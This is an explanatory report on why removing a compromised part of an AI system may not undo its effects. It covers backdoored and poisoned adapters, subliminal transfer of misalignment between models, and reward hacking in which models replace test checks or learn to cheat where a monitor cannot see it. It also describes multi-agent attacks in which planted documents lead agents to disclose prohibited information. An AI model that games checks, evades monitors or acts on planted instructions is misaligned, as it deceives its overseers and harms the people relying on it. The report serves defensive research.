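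Emergent misalignment makes a bad component hard to trace. An investigator who sees extremist answers may search the training data for extremist text and find none, because training on insecure code caused the answers.

Reversing the change looks easy in some experiments. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models further on good answers from a single subject and task. Most of these datasets brought misalignment close to zero, even when the task differed from the one that had caused it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found a steep drop in misalignment after retraining on harmless data. It proposes that a model tends to return towards its earlier state, which can also undo good training.

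Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, dispute how quick the recovery is. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid realignment disappeared once they controlled for response length. Askin and colleagues judged recovery by the models' answers, and a model in which the tendency was only suppressed could also pass that test.

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a behaviour or skill that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples. They treat poisoning, including backdoors, as a clear case. In their other main case, a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another firm's model, without permission, and later has to make its model unlearn that material. The model can pass a test on the original problems by refusing to answer them, but the training may still have made it better at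 mathematics. They therefore recommend testing the model on new problems and comparing it with a reference model. If the reference model lacks the skill, the repaired model should lack it too, however useful the skill is.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), as in the mathematics example, is called distillation. Developers use it to give a student the skills of a stronger teacher, but it can also pass on other things.

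A model's influence can reach a later model through data that seems unrelated to it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often chose the owl.

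A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Its owl score, which measures its preference for owls, is a + b, and a also affects which numbers it produces. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises each weight to 1, which raises its owl score to 2 and changes its numbers. A student that also starts from 0 and is trained only to copy those numbers will raise a to 1. Its owl score is then 1, even though its training data never mentioned owls. In a model from another family, the owl score might depend on b alone, so copying the numbers would not change the score.

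Cloud and colleagues proved a general result along these lines. A simple case is a teacher and student that start from the same weights, where the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by roughly JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student learns by reducing its squared error, its first update is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between that update and the teacher's change is

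Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it farther from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument holds only if J is the same for both models, which is why the shared starting point matters. It covers only one small step and doesn't show how much of a trait the student will acquire over full training.

Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a shift in its internal activations that imitates the effect of the teacher's hidden instruction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a simpler signal in some models. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher started a list with each number. Students trained on these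 still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Searching the data for words about animals would not detect this signal, which is only a slight preference for certain numbers.

The same process can transmit harmful traits. Askin and colleagues used misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B as teachers for students that started as the original model. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that were misaligned. The teachers' rate was 83.3 percent, and the original model's was 6.7 percent.

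| How the student learned | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher rating each word | 67.2 | 24.5 |

For the general prompts, the researchers filtered out misaligned answers before students copied or matched the rest. In the third method, the student never trained on the teacher's writing. Filtering the student's own answers as well removed 15 to 20 percent of them but made no difference.

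In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model passed a trait to a student merely by scoring the student's attempts. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can also pass between models. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points.

### When transfer fails

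In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with numbers, transfer occurred only when the teacher and student shared a starting model or closely matched in behaviour. Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family scored 9.5 percent on letter counting, compared with 9.3 percent for a control student. It was able to learn the skill, reaching 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* detected no transfer from a judge built on a different model.

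Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different models occurs but is usually much weaker. They ran thousands of trials with number lists and many training settings. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those cases.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
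|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some effects were much larger than the medians. One student rose by 61.1 points even though it shared neither its initial weights nor its data order with the teacher. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The models were small, most with 160 million parameters.

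Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), and concluded that adapters caused the effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison with learning rates tuned for each adapter size. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, students with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as their favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students whose weights were all trained.

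Penalties that keep weight changes small also increased transfer, so adapters are not the only cause. Full training can transmit a trait too, though it needs far more data, as Tang and colleagues observed in a Pythia model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly limited student has to find a simple way to fit the data, and adopting the teacher's preference may be one. Developers often choose adapters and penalties to limit side effects, but here both made a side effect worse.

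Nief and colleagues also found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, the model family in which Askin and colleagues saw misalignment pass through ordinary text. So a failure to transfer through one kind of data doesn't rule out transfer through another.

Their third kind of failure involved the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. One set of students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without it, compared with a usual rate of 8.9 percent. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of students that had stopped showing a trait in this way. Without the system prompt, their owl-trained students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the students' internal signals were still shifted in the teacher's direction on every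 test prompt. When the researchers added this shift to the original model's signals, that model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers, also without the system prompt. The students still had the trait, but a test without the training system prompt would have missed it.

Asking only about the teacher's own favourite can also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may pick up a trait related to the teacher's.

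### Repairing the later models

Withdrawing a compromised teacher doesn't change the weights of students it has already trained, and those students can become teachers. Vo and colleagues tested this over ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the original model trained on number lists from the generation before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation of students and 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the teacher produced plenty of usable lists. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out.

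The never-exposed reference for a student is the same student trained without the compromised teacher's outputs. Developers can build it by retraining from a clean starting model if they recorded which data came from which teacher. They would have to do the same for every later model in the chain. Training by an aligned teacher may be an easier repair. Askin and colleagues found that it brought misaligned students nearly back to the original model's level. However, those students had become misaligned by training directly on bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on a trait inherited from a teacher.

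Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models along with the data behind them. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes two settlements by the US Federal Trade Commission. The first concerned data taken from Facebook users and covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" those data. The second, in 2021, required the photo company Everalbum to delete models developed "using" improperly obtained user data, and the company confirmed a year later that it had. The first wording seems more likely to cover a student model trained only on a deleted model's outputs, because the student never used the original data. In the latest case, settled on March 30, 2026, the dating service OkCupid had given about three million users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai for training facial recognition. *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI*, by the lawyer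 Don Ho (2026), says that OkCupid's owner paid nothing. Clarifai reportedly deleted the photographs and the models under pressure from the agency. The agency may be moving away from this remedy, though. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that on the day of the OkCupid settlement one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures".

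## Does detaching an adapter restore a clean model?

Detaching an adapter can be an exact repair. If nobody has merged its table, BA, into the base weights, W, the model goes back to using W, which never changed. The operator can check this if the base model is public, because its weights can be verified by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file (Lelle, 2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*).

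But restoring a clean base model does not fix systems that people built while the adapter was attached. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included part of a benchmark's test set, then built recommendation systems on the contaminated model. The main score was the chance that a system ranks an item a user liked above one the user didn't. These systems scored between 12.5 percent lower and 7.0 percent higher than systems built on the clean model. For book recommendations, one system fell 9.1 percent and another rose 7.0 percent, which reversed their ranking. Some of these systems involve further training on top of the model, which detaching the adapter would not undo.

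### Merging and subtraction

After a merge, an operator who kept a copy of W can restore it. One who kept only the adapter can subtract BA from the merged table, W + BA, which gives W in exact arithmetic. Most software multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a setting. With α = 64 and r = 32, the multiplier is 2, so subtracting unscaled BA would remove only half of the adapter.

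Computers also round the weights they store. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A weight of 0.998 plus an adapter's 0.013 is 1.011, which it stores as 1.01. Subtracting 0.013 gives 0.997 instead of 0.998. Errors of this size rarely matter, but they grow if someone compresses the merged model. With the 4-bit step of 0.1 from the earlier example, a weight of 0.52 plus an adapter's 0.02 is 0.54, which rounds to 0.5. Subtracting 0.02 then gives 0.48 instead of 0.52, because rounding had already erased the adapter's change.

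Subtraction also restores the original weights only if nothing else has changed since the merge. If someone trained the merged model further, subtracting BA leaves the changes from that training in place, and those changes may have depended on the adapter.

### Training on top of a bad adapter

Suppose a model has a single weight of 6, and a bad adapter adds 3, making 9. With that adapter still attached, a developer trains a second adapter for a task that needs a weight of 10, so the second adapter learns to add 1. When the developer later removes the bad adapter, the weight becomes 6 + 1 = 7. Had the bad adapter never existed, the second adapter would have learned to add 4, and the weight would be 10.

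More generally, let W be the base weight, A the bad adapter's change and T the target. The second adapter learns T − W − A, so removing the bad adapter leaves

W + (T − W − A) = T − A

The bad adapter's influence remains at full size, with the opposite sign. To match the never-exposed reference, the developer has to retrain the second adapter on the clean base.

In a real model the two adapters may overlap only partly. The second adapter compensates for effects that show up in its own training data. If a backdoor doesn't change ordinary behaviour, there is almost nothing for clean training to correct, so removing the backdoor should cause little mismatch. Removing an adapter that shifts everyday answers should cause more.

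Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found this kind of dependence in Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. They detached a safeguard rather than a harmful component, but the arithmetic is the same. They trained a safety adapter to stop the model from producing nudity, using two methods, ESD and SDD. Then they trained a second adapter on harmless cartoon-style images, with the safety adapter either attached or temporarily detached. They attached both adapters for the final test. The table shows the percentage of test images with exposed body parts, with the last two columns averaged over three sets of cartoon images.

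| Safety method | Before the second adapter | Safety adapter attached during training | Detached during training, then reattached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

The finished models differ only in what was attached while the second adapter trained. When the safety adapter was attached, the second adapter seems to have learned to partly cancel it. Unsafe images became more common early in training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Subtracting the second adapter from the base model also reduced nudity somewhat, as one would expect if that adapter had learned the opposite of the safety adapter.

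Another test by Kim and colleagues closely resembles the one-weight example. They trained a second adapter on five photographs of sneakers with the safety adapter attached, then removed the safety adapter. The model produced harmful images 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they trained the second adapter without the safety adapter. Removing the safeguard left the model worse than if it had never had one, which is the direction the formula predicts, though this is a single small case.

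### Copies, caches and mixtures

Detaching an adapter also does not change anything the model produced while using it. Other models may have trained on its answers, a route that the experiments on inherited traits in the previous section measured directly. An agent may still be reading notes that the adapted model wrote.

The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results, is a smaller problem. If an operator detaches the adapter mid-conversation but keeps the cache, the model continues from results calculated with W + BA. Clearing the cache and reprocessing the text removes this influence completely.

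Mixing adapters can make it hard to remove one of them, for purely algebraic reasons. If someone added two adapters together, subtracting one leaves the other. But some ways of combining adapters average the thin tables B and A separately. For example, suppose each table is a single number, so an adapter's change is B times A. The bad adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, for a change of 6, and the good one has B = 4 and A = 1, for a change of 4. The averaged tables are 3 and 2, so the mixture's change is 6. Subtracting half of the bad adapter's change leaves 3, but half of the good adapter's change is 2. The extra 1 comes from multiplying one adapter's B by the other's A. An operator who has the good adapter's original file should use it rather than try to separate the mixture.

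### Repairing a backdoored adapter

Detaching a backdoored adapter also removes the skill it was meant to provide, so an operator who needs that skill has a reason to try to repair the adapter instead. Lelle trained adapters to recognise messages that try to hijack a chatbot. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough for a trigger phrase to get every hijacking attempt past the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while its accuracy on ordinary messages stayed at about 95 percent. With ten poisoned examples, the trigger almost never worked.

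In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested one such repair on adapters that were supposed to teach mathematics. Five kinds of backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The repair starts from the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal signals on harmful and on harmless prompts. Backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. While the model runs, LoRA-Patch adds a correction to the signals in the last eight layers, mostly along the base model's refusal direction. It doesn't need the trigger or any poisoned examples.

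The table gives averages over the five backdoors, in percent.

| Model | Trigger works, no repair | After more training on clean data | With LoRA-Patch | Maths accuracy, before and after LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 72.3, 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 72.7 | 40.2 | 70.6, 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 | 78.6 | 50.1 | 59.7, 57.4 |

Clean training again left the backdoors almost untouched. LoRA-Patch did far better, but the trigger still worked in 39 to 50 percent of cases. The patch also leaves the adapter's weights unchanged, so the full backdoor returns if someone loads the adapter without the patch. Because the patch strengthens refusal, there is little reason to expect it to help with a backdoor like Lelle's, which changes a classifier's output.

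A repair can instead edit the adapter's weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmful examples. The weight changes from such training can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. When the training was short and changed only the attention weights, removing the two strongest patterns restored refusals in four models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training procedure weakened the repair, so success on several models doesn't guarantee that it will work on another adapter.

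Lee and colleagues also asked whether the damage has a fixed location. They copied internal signals from the original model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, and found a depth at which this restored refusals. Then they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. With 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell to nearly zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying had restored refusals at layer 15, but after training with the frozen layers it restored them at layers 27 and 28, above the frozen part. Freezing helped against slight contamination. With 5 percent harmful examples, Llama still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, but with 15 percent it refused only 8 to 14 percent.

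### Switching off parts inside the model

An operator might try to disable the internal parts responsible for a behaviour, such as particular neurons or an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text. Unlike an adapter, these parts were never separate from the network, and the rest of it adapted to them during training, as the second adapter adapted to the first.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, the smaller units within a layer, across a wide range of text, though the compensation was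 imperfect and noisy.

Researchers measure this "self-repair" by comparing a part's direct contribution with the loss when they disable it:

change in score ≈ −direct contribution + self-repair

If a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, but disabling it lowers the score by only 1.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.8. The amount of self-repair can change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one head grew steadily during fine-tuning, then shifted abruptly.

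Parts of a network may oppose one another all the time, which would explain apparent "repair" more simply than other parts reacting to a loss. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the model's internal signals. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed that contribution less, and in some cases began adding to the signal in the same direction. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate mechanism might cause the next layer to add in the same direction.

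Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the opposition more precisely. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just disabling these neurons, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about true or false) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later unit supported the verdict:

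E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's support when the signal is absent, and γ measures how the unit responds to the signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit's support in normal operation is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it works against the verdict. Without the signal, its support is 0.5. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who saw only the second result might think a backup had switched on.

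Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 had a reliable slope. Fifty-two of these opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Earlier researchers had credited part of self-repair to the network's automatic rescaling of its signals, but in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent. The evidence covers one task and one position in the text, and they picked units whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in an image model and showed that it depended on what the disabled block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

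A model trained without the main neurons would presumably not have developed units to oppose them. Disabling the main neurons leaves those opposing units in place, so the result differs from a model trained without them. Tests also become harder to interpret, because a small loss of performance after disabling a part doesn't prove that the part was unimportant, and continued bad behaviour doesn't prove that there is a second copy. However, these experiments concern ordinary abilities and do not show that networks compensate for the loss of a backdoor.

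### Making the unwanted part removable

Developers can also plan for removal before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, called gradient routing. Developers choose which weights each training example may change. They restrict unwanted examples to a designated part of the network, then delete that part after training. An early test used a tiny model that moved around a five-by-five grid. Later projects applied the method to pretraining and to sets of modules built on a shared core.

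*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The method, GRAFT, attaches two new adapters, "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model. An automatic monitor flags some of the cheating. Training on flagged attempts changes only the forget adapter, while training on all other attempts changes both. After training, the developers remove the forget adapter.

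In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target, and return its answer with the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check, by deleting the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught the model only when it replaced the check.

| Version of the model | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7 |
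| Trained with a penalty for detected cheating | about 26 |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22 |
| GRAFT, both adapters attached | up to 38 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6 |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed. The 22 percent result shows that a removable adapter is not enough by itself, because the cheating spreads into the part that stays unless routing is used, in which case almost none leaked. The model also solved 79 percent of problems honestly, up from 60 percent before. The cheating had carried over to a different set of programming problems, where removing the adapter cut the rate from 39.6 percent to 9.9 percent, close to the original model's 11.5 percent.

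The setting may explain part of this success. A model that already earns full marks by replacing the check gains little from finding other cheats, and the undetectable kinds never became common during training. But in some of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, undetectable cheating occurred throughout training, and removing the forget adapter still eliminated most of it.

GRAFT also faces the problem in the one-weight example. A retain adapter trained only alongside the forget adapter may learn 1 when it needs 4. Ward and colleagues therefore trained the retain adapter by itself part of the time, on separate tasks that offered no way to cheat. Leaving out this separate training made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, but in the toy tasks it reduced performance to nearly zero in two cases and below the original model's in a third.

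They then trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of the cheating labelled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent of them, as did the model before training. Training on the bad sessions with GRAFT therefore left the model less likely to cheat on request than if it had never seen them. Without the instruction to cheat, the differences between most methods were too small to interpret. Each result came from a single training run.

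Removing the forget adapter can also remove useful skills, because unflagged good examples change both adapters. In four of five variations on the programming prompts, removing it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. GRAFT fails if the model cheats on every attempt, because it then has no honest work to learn from. It also fails if what the forget adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't extend to undetected cheating. The developers must also recognise some of the bad behaviour during training, so the method can't help with an ordinary adapter that turns out to be poisoned months later.

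## What remains after a compromised subagent is shut down?

Suppose a purchasing office gives its supplier review to a team of four subagents. One collects risk scores, another compares suppliers, a third plans the orders, and a fourth writes the ordering software. An attacker has taken over the subagent that collects scores, and it reports a false risk score of 60 for a good supplier. The report goes into the shared transcript, and the software running the team then labels the supplier "high-risk" in its summary. The comparing subagent repeats that judgment, the planning subagent leaves the supplier out, and the coding subagent writes a rule that blocks orders to it. Somebody then discovers the attack and shuts down the compromised subagent.

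The shutdown prevents further false reports, but it changes nothing that the team has already stored or produced.

| Where the claim has reached | What is left after the shutdown | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared transcript | The report, and other agents' messages repeating it | Deleting all of these messages |
| Running summary | The words "high-risk" | Rebuilding the summary without those messages |
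| Another agent's reasoning | Its conclusion about the supplier | Asking the agent again with a clean input |
| Plan and code | The missing orders and the blocking rule | Redoing the work and reversing its effects |

This is easier to repair than poisoned training data because the agents' weights haven't changed. An agent whose input contains no trace of the false score is the same as one that never received it, but finding every trace is hard.

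### Removing the agent partway

There is little direct evidence on shutdowns. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts only 27 of 435 works as relevant to recovery. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how much stored information it loses or what resources it requires. A few experiments do stop a bad agent partway through a task and measure what the other agents do next.

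In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which people move an object. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where it ended up. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Only two agents know about the last move, and one of them might falsely claim that somebody later put the turnip back in the bottle.

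In the removal test, which used GPT-5.5 and 120 stories, the compromised agent made one statement and left before the other four agents began three rounds of discussion. At least three of the four found the right location in 77.5 percent of runs when the statement contained nothing useful, but in only 30.8 percent when it was a lie. The agent was absent from the discussion in both cases, so the difference comes from the lie. In the last round, 273 honest agents across all the runs still cited the false statement, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave. When the liar stayed throughout, more agents cited its claim, but this had only a limited effect on the final votes, and the success rate was close to the rate after removal.

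In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system where a claim could persist in more places. Six agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. One of them promoted an invented claim and wrote articles supporting it. Honest agents that accepted the claim wrote articles too. After five rounds, the researchers removed the promoter but left the articles and memories in place. The table gives the percentage of honest agents that accepted the claim.

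| Model and type of claim | At withdrawal | Five rounds later | Five rounds later, promoter still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, highly plausible | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, impossible | 71.4 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, highly plausible | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, impossible | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.9 |

Acceptance never moved by more than 0.8 points after the withdrawal at any level of plausibility. When asked about the claims with no messages, articles or memories, Qwen accepted 4.1 percent and Llama 9.1 percent. Sending a correction to every honest agent after the withdrawal reduced acceptance from 84.4 to 27.8 percent. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced it to 57.1 percent.

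The claims were about invented things, so the models had little knowledge that could contradict them. The withdrawal test also used only small models. While the promoter was active, some larger models accepted claims less often, at an average of 50.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 35.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But larger models did not always accept fewer claims, since acceptance rose from 85.0 percent for Qwen3-8B to 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues did not report results for the larger models after a withdrawal.

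In a third experiment, *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished attackers from "infected" agents, which start with a correct answer and switch to the attacker's. The researchers let the attackers act for one round, then defended the team against either the attackers alone or both groups. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents in place raised the success rate of attacks through agents' memories by 11 points and of attacks through their tools by 30 points.

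### What a summary keeps

A running summary can pass on a message's influence without its wording, for example by calling a discussion "heated". Wang and colleagues, who gave this example, measured the influence in simulated Reddit discussions of 200 political posts. They ran each discussion twice with the same random seed, changing only whether the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile or constructive. All the later agents had the same neutral instructions.

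In the main test, the replies formed a chain, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages and the summaries. Each later agent read the running summary and the message it was answering. An automatic filter scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with a flagging threshold of 0.5.

Every summary passed the filter. The average score was 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the neutral ones. But the messages that agents wrote after reading these summaries averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. The researchers call the difference, 0.140, the sub-threshold propagation gap:

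SPG(τ) = E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, neutral run]

Here tox is the filter's score, τ is the threshold, and E is an average. The formula counts only messages that follow a summary the filter would pass. The gap stayed at about 0.14 for thresholds from 0.03 to 0.5.

| Set-up | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chain, agents read the summary and the previous message | 0.140 |
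| Chain, agents read only the summary | 0.097 |
| Tree, with several replies to each message | 0.049 |
| Chain, rewriting finished summaries that the filter flags | 0.086 |
| Chain, rewriting flagged messages before summarising | 0.0006 |
| Chain, redacting flagged messages before summarising | 0.0004 |

Cleaning the messages first worked better because the filter could detect them. In two published examples, the hostile messages scored above 0.9. The summaries described the quarrel politely and scored far below 0.5, so a program that rewrites only flagged summaries had almost nothing to rewrite. The software then used each summary that passed to build the next one. Cleaning messages before storage also changed the transcript, so it may have blocked a second route of influence.

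The size of the effect is uncertain. When agents read only the summary, average toxicity across all later messages rose by 0.012, although the gap was 0.097. Every summary passed the filter, so one would expect these figures to be closer. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.015. Cleaning either the messages or the summaries reduced it to about 0.005 or less, and the difference between the two methods was too small to show which worked better. The summarising instructions also asked for the "tone" of the discussion, which may have led the model to preserve the hostility.

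The experiment uses toxicity as a proxy for influence in general because a program can score it easily. The false risk score could also survive summarising, because a filter that looks for the number 60 would miss a summary that says "high-risk". The experiment doesn't show how often false facts survive in this way.

### Other agents' answers

Agents can adopt a false claim without repeating it. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer after every round. The share of ordinary agents that ended with the chosen false answer was 0.6 percent with no attacker, 44.8 percent with one attacker and 60.5 percent with three.

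With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. In one example, an agent that had already switched to the false answer only asked the others why sources disagreed. An operator who looked only for public endorsements would miss most of the affected agents.

Agents that had switched also seemed to influence others. The chance that an agent would switch in a given round rose from 9 percent when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66 percent when five or more had. About 80 percent of the eventual damage was present by round four, so a shutdown would have to come early to prevent most of it. Each agent could see only the current round and the previous five, so a removed attacker's own messages would soon have dropped out of view. But the researchers didn't test a shutdown, so we don't know whether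 the other agents would have kept repeating the claim, as they did in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

More structured teams can be much harder to mislead. In *MADBench* (2026), agents proposed answers before debating them. Even with three of five agents compromised, at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The attack still succeeded 28.3 percent of the time when the three attackers gave the same wrong answer. Most of that damage should disappear if the operator discards the attackers' answers and recounts the rest.

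*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a related advantage for voting without discussion. A single misinformed agent could persuade others in a debate, but in a majority vote the others outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, though, debate did better than voting. Recording each agent's answer before it read the others' messages would at least let an operator return to answers those messages had not influenced.

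### When instructions spread

A compromised agent can pass on instructions as well as false facts. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction designed to make the team destroy its equipment. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, so a search for the original text would miss many later versions.

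The researchers tested four defences. Two added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other two, which they called "vaccines", added a false memory in which the agent had refused an unrelated malicious request. One defence of each type also encouraged agents to warn the others. To see whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers checked how often they would follow unusual but harmless instructions. The figures are percentages averaged over five models.

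| Defence | Runs without the destructive outcome | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Instructions to be alert | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Instructions to be alert and warn others | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0 | 87.6 |

Safety instructions prevented some attacks but made agents much less cooperative. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of harmless but odd instructions followed fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 or 16.7 percent, depending on how the safety instructions were worded. The false memories did not reduce cooperation on average. With GPT-3.5, however, safety instructions made the model less safe, lowering its success rate from 86.1 percent to 72.2 or 66.7 percent. Following odd instructions is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o,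 are now old.

All these defences were in place before the attack. They can limit how far an instruction spreads before anyone shuts down the compromised agent, but the experiment did not test whether they help a team recover afterwards.

### When the source is lost

If the team's summary describes the supplier only as "high-risk", next month's agents may take this as the office's own judgment. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate version of this problem, in which an attacker uploaded documents that looked like company policy to an information store shared by several agents. In later sessions, the agents retrieved them as trusted guidance, with no indication of where they came from. In 59 of 65 cases, agents cited the planted document as authority for disclosing prohibited information, then disclosed it.

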